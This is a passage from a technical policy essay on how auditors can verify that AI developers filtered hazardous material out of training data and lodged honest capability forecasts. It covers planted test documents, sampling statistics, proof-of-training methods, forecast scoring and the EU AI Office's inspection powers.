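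Verbatim copying is stronger evidence. If a model can complete a long, unusual passage word for word, its training data almost certainly contained that passage, though perhaps in a quotation or a copy on another website.

Membership inference, which tests whether a document was in a model's training data, provides only weak evidence about a filter when applied to one document, even if the result is correct. Every filter misses some documents, so one hazardous paper in the training data does not show that the filter was bad. If the paper was absent, the model may still have learned the same facts from other sources. Membership inference would be more useful for estimating what share of a large collection got through the filter, but this requires a reliable signal from many documents.

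A single confirmed CSAM file in the training data would matter legally, but most testers cannot lawfully hold the known image they would need to compare with a model's output. Specialists with legal permission could make this comparison for an image generator, but a negative result would not show that the dataset contained no CSAM.

### Why access through an interface is not enough

Suppose one company removes all hazardous biology from its training data and also trains its model to decline questions about it. Another company removes none, but uses software that blocks every hazardous answer. Users will get the same replies from both, so outsiders cannot learn from the replies which company filtered its training data, however many questions they ask.

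A tester has to separate the model from the software around it, but an ordinary interface does not let the tester switch off the screening or examine the model's internal activity. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, but they can screen the training text and refuse the material the test requires. Many interfaces also do not provide the token probabilities needed for membership inference. A company can also change the model between tests.

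Outsiders can still prove through an interface that a filter failed. They would need to get around the refusals, get correct and specific answers from the model, and be sure that the company's system did not look the answers up in the background. A company's claim to have removed a subject is therefore easier to disprove through an interface than to confirm.

### Models with public training data

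If the developer publishes the training data, outsiders can search it for a document instead of inferring whether the document was included. The Olmo developers released their data, and O'Brien and colleagues released data, filtering code and a set of models trained with different filters. Outsiders can run a different classifier on the text that the filter kept and ask specialists to check what it flags, to see whether the original filter missed a whole topic or language. They can also test membership inference on these models, where they can check its answers against the published data, before relying on it for a closed model.

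Openness also let Stanford researchers find CSAM in LAION-5B. Outsiders can't inspect the private datasets behind most commercial image generators, so they have to rely on companies' own accounts, like those in Thorn's unaudited progress report.

A developer that publishes its training data could still train on additional, unpublished material, and membership inference would be unlikely to reveal this unless the tester knew what to look for. Publishing the dataset both before and after filtering would also show attackers everything the developer considered hazardous, much as a simple correction to LAION-5B would have exposed the suspected links. A developer can avoid this by publishing only the filtered version, but then only someone with access to both versions inside the company could measure how much harmless science the filter removed.

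## Inspecting the data and the estimate inside the company

An auditor inside the company can read the training data, run the filter and take a copy of the forecast before anyone knows the result. Much of this has to happen before training starts. An auditor who arrives after release can still sample the data, but it is too late to plant test documents or collect a forecast that nobody could have revised to fit the result. The examples below use an invented dataset of about a billion documents.

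An auditor needs more than the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the same data can lead to many different models, depending on their design, the learning algorithm and the settings. The auditor should also ask for the filter's code and thresholds, the records of the training run, and copies of the model saved during it.

### Fixing the list of files

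The auditor first asks for a list of every file, with an exact hash of each. The raw data, the removed documents and the remaining documents should each have a separate list, with a new set of lists for midtraining and post-training. A program then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the Merkle root. Adding, deleting or changing one file changes the root.

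The developer gives the auditor the root hash before training and can keep the files. When the auditor later asks for a document, the developer has to produce the one whose hash leads to that root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger of this kind that also records the model's starting and final parameters. Checking the ledger shows whether anyone altered the records afterwards, but not whether the training happened as recorded.

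The list could also be incomplete. A rough check is to compare it with the computation used in training, which is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion listed tokens should need 9 × 10²³ operations. If the computing records show 10²⁴, a tenth of the computation is unexplained. Restarts after hardware failures might account for it, or the developer might have trained on about 550 billion unlisted tokens. This check finds only large omissions. A hundred thousand hazardous papers of 10,000 tokens each would add 0.02 per cent to the total, which is too little to detect this way.

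### Planting test documents and rerunning the filter

Before the filter runs, the auditor adds documents to the raw data that the filter should catch. These documents need ordinary formats and plausible web addresses so that nobody at the company can pick them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends secure test environments where the company cannot observe or influence the auditor's tests. To test the filter on weapons-related text, the auditor should plant proxy knowledge rather than working instructions. Any planted document that passes the filter must be removed before training, which is easy because the auditor has its hash.

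Suppose the filter catches 190 of 200 planted documents. Its recall is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 91 to 97 per cent. The number of hazardous documents left in the data then follows from the number removed:

missed = hazardous documents removed × (1 − recall) / recall.

If specialists estimate that 190,000 of the removed documents were truly hazardous, the filter missed about 10,000 more. That figure would be about 19,000 at one end of the interval and about 6,000 at the other.

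The overall recall depends on which documents the auditor chose to plant, so the results for each type are more informative.

| Type of planted document | Planted | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in English | 100 | 99 | 99% | 95–100% |
| Lectures and news articles in English | 50 | 49 | 98% | 90–100% |
| Documents in other languages | 50 | 42 | 84% | 71–92% |
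| All | 200 | 190 | 95% | 91–97% |

If most of the real hazardous text were in other languages, the filter's true recall would be closer to 84 per cent than to 95. The test also covers only the kinds of document the auditor thought of. It is worth planting some harmless near misses too, such as papers on vaccine manufacture, to see how many the filter wrongly removes.

The auditor then draws perhaps 10,000 raw documents at random, runs the filter on them with the recorded settings, and compares the results with the developer's lists. If every decision matches, the true rate of mismatches is very probably below 3 in 10,000. Decisions may differ for a few documents with scores at the threshold, because different chips round numbers differently. Larger discrepancies can mean that the developer used another threshold, or that somebody put a valued source back after filtering. A perfect match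 shows only that the developer ran the filter it described, which could still work poorly.

### Sampling what remains

Random sampling can find kinds of hazardous document that nobody thought to plant. But because these documents are rare, even a large sample gives a weak guarantee. Suppose specialists read 300,000 random documents from the filtered data and find nothing hazardous. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share p of hazardous documents is the value at which such a result would have a 5 per cent chance:

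(1 − p)^300,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000.

In a billion documents, this bound still allows for 10,000 hazardous ones. It assumes that the readers recognise every hazardous document they read; if they recognise only 80 per cent, the bound rises to 12,500. Reading the sample takes 5,000 hours at a minute per document. Even with perfect recognition, the readers would have to read 30 million documents to lower the bound to 100.

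The auditor can find far more by concentrating on suspicious material. Suppose 10,000 hazardous documents do remain, and a second classifier puts 8,000 of them among its million highest-scoring documents. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the whole dataset would probably contain none. The same number drawn from the top million would contain about 80. To turn this into an estimate, the auditor multiplies by the size of the group over the size of the sample:

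80 × 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 8,000, with a margin of about 1,800 either way.

This second classifier should not be the developer's own, because that one gave low scores to the documents it missed. The auditor can also oversample scientific archives, documents just below the developer's threshold, and text similar to the planted documents that got through the filter.

However, weighted sampling does little to strengthen the overall guarantee. The other 999 million documents still need a random sample, and finding no failures in 290,000 of them would again be consistent with about 10,000 failures among them. But the auditor can show the developer 80 real failures, which the developer can use to repair the filter before training starts.

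### Checking that the model learned from the audited data

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that even if a dataset is shown to be clean, the model may not be, because the developer may have trained it on different data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a solution to this problem a proof of training data, meaning a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over the data, the training code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier can then do the following:

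- **Check the starting point and the order.** A program derives both the initial weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document would give an unrelated order, so a developer cannot easily find an innocent-looking dataset that fits the checkpoints of another run.
- **Look for fresh memories.** A model briefly predicts text it has just trained on better than other text. The verifier measures this as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on the document. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that document.
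- **Retrain a stretch.** The verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones, allowing for small differences caused by the hardware.

Choi and colleagues needed only 1 per cent of the documents for the memory test. They estimate that the first two checks take 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. For a run like Olmo 3's, up to the end of midtraining and long-document training, that would cost about $30,000, excluding retraining.

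Choi and colleagues tested the checks mainly on a model of 124 million parameters. The memory test could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data it claimed to have used. In a filter audit, however, the concern is that a developer might present the filtered dataset but secretly train on the removed documents as well. They acknowledge that the memory test cannot detect such additions, because the verifier does not know which documents to test.

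An auditor of a filter is better placed because the removed documents are on the list. The auditor can run the memory test on a sample of them at every checkpoint, and a jump in the results would suggest that the developer had put them back in the training data. Choi and colleagues did not try this use. The test would miss hazardous documents that were never on any list.

Retraining can expose those too, if the auditor picks the right stretch. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor retrains 20 at random, or 2 per cent of the run. If the developer added text in 100 stretches, the chance of picking at least one of them is 88 per cent. If it added text in only 10, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Unusually large changes in the weights can show where to look. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning by an outside contractor, uses records of each step to divide the steps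 into groups and samples at random within them. This is the same idea as weighting a document sample towards suspicious material.

The method has two gaps that are serious for a frontier developer. Choi and colleagues say it misses small additions of data, and a few thousand hazardous papers would be a small addition. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the training data does not exist in advance.

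### Later methods and their costs

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to address the problem of added data. Their software runs beside the training program and records a hash of each batch of data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update. It signs the records in a chain, so that changing one later breaks the rest. It also replays a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that the declared data produced the change.

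For a model of 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. In tests, the system almost always detected text that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that matter in data-poisoning attacks. Liu and Sharma found that the statistical method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions.

Replaying 1 per cent of the updates can still miss very small additions. If replay were the only protection, a developer that cheated in 300 updates would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught, but the chance would fall to 10 per cent if it cheated in only ten. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge or copy this program, but a company with skilled engineers and full control of the hardware might be able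 to.

An auditor could use the finished record to check whether a given hazardous paper was in the training data. That check would miss a paraphrase of the paper, because its hash would be different, so the auditor still has to sample and read the data.

Exact replay is a stricter alternative. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Honest runs on different chips therefore gradually diverge, and a verifier has to tolerate small differences that might hide cheating. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every operation. Anyone can repeat one step of their model's pretraining on an ordinary computer and get identical weights, so many volunteers could divide the run among them.

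The method took about five times the computing time of ordinary optimised training. A company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would hardly accept that. Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, whose proprietary library makes the exact replay possible, so an auditor would also have to trust or inspect that library.

| Method | Reported cost | Largest model | Main weakness in a filter audit |
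|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of training computation, plus retraining | 1 billion parameters, though mostly 124 million | Misses small additions; excludes reinforcement learning |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion | Depends on a program the developer must be unable to forge |
| Donaghy and colleagues | About 5 times the training time | 1.6 billion | Too expensive for a frontier run |

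None of these experiments came near the size of a frontier model. The methods also check only the training run that the developer declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that record all traffic entering and leaving a computing cluster, but it does not address undeclared clusters. At a minimum, the auditor should compare the weights the developer releases or serves with the last audited checkpoint. Otherwise the developer could fine-tune the model on the removed papers after the audit.

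### When the auditor may not see the data

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, the weights and the code, all of which companies regard as trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point to one solution already used in company takeovers, where a separate "clean team" examines confidential files in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. An AI auditor could similarly work on the company's premises, on monitored computers, and take out only the counts and conclusions.

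For stronger technical protection, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test, and the hardware certifies the result without revealing either side's material to the other. The proposal covers testing models, but an auditor could use the same arrangement to run a secret classifier over private training data. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related system, so far only on small models that were not in commercial use.

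A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data. They could usefully request the number of training documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist.

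These proofs are still far too slow for whole training runs. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and Olmo 3 is about 3,000 times larger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an alternative proposal, in which the verifier can replay parts of the run on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving how well the finished model predicts test sequences. The developer commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the sequences. This could confirm that a private model is bad at predicting virology papers, but not that a filter was the reason.

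**Child sexual abuse material.** An auditor without legal authority must not open suspected CSAM, and nobody may plant it. The auditor can instead plant exact and resized copies of harmless images and add the original images' hashes to the list of known files. If the system finds the exact copies but none of the resized ones, the developer is relying on exact matching alone. The exercise also tests whether staff isolate the files, keep the right records and prepare a report, which somebody must intercept before it reaches the authorities. It does not measure how well a classifier finds new abuse images. Only an organisation that may lawfully hold such images can measure that, so the auditor has to rely on its certificate.

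Anthropic's work with NNSA, the U.S. nuclear weapons agency, is the best available example of how to test a filter whose full criteria are classified. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that its staff could lawfully read it. Anthropic built a classifier from this list, and the two organizations tested the classifier with the synthetic prompts described earlier.

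Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent even though none of those 80 was flagged. In use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, but reviewing related conversations together corrected those errors.

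The classifier screens conversations, not training data. In a training filter, a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent would remove 40 million of every billion harmless documents. To test such a filter, the agency and the company would have to repeat the exercise with synthetic papers, web pages and manuals, and with many more harmless documents. The agency could keep the reasons for its labels secret and tell the company only which broad types of document the filter had missed. An auditor without security clearance could confirm that the test took place and how the agency scored it, but not whether the agency had tested for the right things.

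### Lodging and scoring the forecast

The auditor's main task with a capability estimate is to ensure that nobody can change it once the results are known. Before training starts, the developer files either the estimate or a hash of it with the auditor, keeping the text itself if it files only the hash. Each estimate gets a date and a number in a single series, so the developer cannot file five and later show only the best one. The auditor also needs the calculations and proxy results behind each estimate, which go beyond the documents listed in NIST's draft.

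A forecast that anyone can score must include the exact test and set-up, the planned effective compute, a central estimate, a range with a stated probability, and the chance of crossing each threshold that would trigger a safeguard. If the developer later doubles the size of the run, the auditor can recalculate the forecast with the method the developer filed instead of excusing the error.

Suppose the developer files the example forecast from earlier: a central estimate of 60 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of a score between 50 and 69, and a 22 per cent chance of passing the threshold of 65. The finished model scores 66, which is inside the range but above the threshold. On the log-odds scale, the central estimate was too low by 0.26, a small error compared with the surprises described earlier.

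A common way to score the threshold forecast is the Brier score:

(forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the model crossed the threshold and 0 if it did not.

Here the score is 0.61, where lower is better. It would have been 0.05 if the model had stayed below the threshold, and a developer that always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 22 per cent chance happen about one time in five. Forecasting skill should be judged by the average score over many forecasts.

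Coverage is the share of results that fall inside the lodged ranges. If 80 per cent ranges are well calibrated, they should contain about eight out of ten results. Seven could easily be bad luck, but five would mean the ranges are probably too narrow, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time.

A developer could get perfect coverage by making every range absurdly wide. The auditor can discourage this by adding the width to a penalty for misses. For an 80 per cent range, the standard formula is

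score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result missed it.

| Lodged range | Result | Width | Penalty | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 66% | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 50–69% | 75% | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| 20–95% | 66% | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The range of 20 to 95 contains the result but scores almost as badly as the narrow range that missed. This is sensible, because nobody could plan safeguards around a range that wide.

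Frontier companies train few large models, so a useful record of forecasts takes years to build. Forecasts for ten tests on one model are not independent, since a wrong estimate of algorithmic efficiency would skew all of them. The developer can build the record faster by also filing forecasts for its trial runs and for checkpoints of the main run.

The auditor should examine the final test as closely as the forecast, because a developer that predicted a low score could get one by testing the model halfheartedly. The auditor should repeat at least some of the tests on a version without refusal training, and try better prompts and fine-tuning. The auditor should also ask what the company did with the forecast, since even an accurate forecast did not help the filter if it reached the data team after pretraining had begun.

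### Who may inspect

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). According to Mondaq, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office request documentation and any further information needed to show that a developer is meeting its duties. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

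The AI Office can probably ask developers of the riskiest models for filter logs and for any capability estimate that supports their risk assessment, as well as the data curation records described earlier. Its power to evaluate applies to the model, so sampling the training data would depend on a broad reading of "further information". Developers may not have estimated capabilities before training.

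The AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. One group of requests concerned missing training summaries, and a second covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received the second group. As Mondaq describes them, neither group covered forecasts or filters for weapons-related text.

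Staffing is likely to limit such work more than the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Reading one random sample of 300,000 documents would take all of them about three and a half weeks.

Private auditors have only the access a company grants them. Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author works at the auditing organisation AVERI, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The last column below is an inference, based on the documents available to the auditor at each level, about whether the auditor could obtain a capability estimate.

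| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access to training data | Access to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | None, only the company's statements about training | Only if the company chooses to include it |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the data and samples of the training logs | Likely, through safety cases and records of decisions |
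| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All of it, with cryptographic evidence of how training went | Yes, and the auditor reviews decisions as the company makes them |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of it, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Yes |

At the second level, an auditor could plant documents, rerun the filter and score forecasts. Brundage and colleagues say an audit at this level can detect carelessness and selective reporting of results, but not undisclosed training runs or sophisticated fraud. Proving what data a model was trained on belongs to the third level, which they thought might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

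A first-level auditor would test the finished model and accept the company's word about its data, which is little better than what outsiders can already do. A company that wants credit for its filter should therefore pay for at least a second-level audit and sign the contract before it collects the data.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This rule would be useful for training data. If a developer won't let an auditor sample the data, plant a test or rerun the filter, the auditor should report that the filter is unverified, however good its description sounds.
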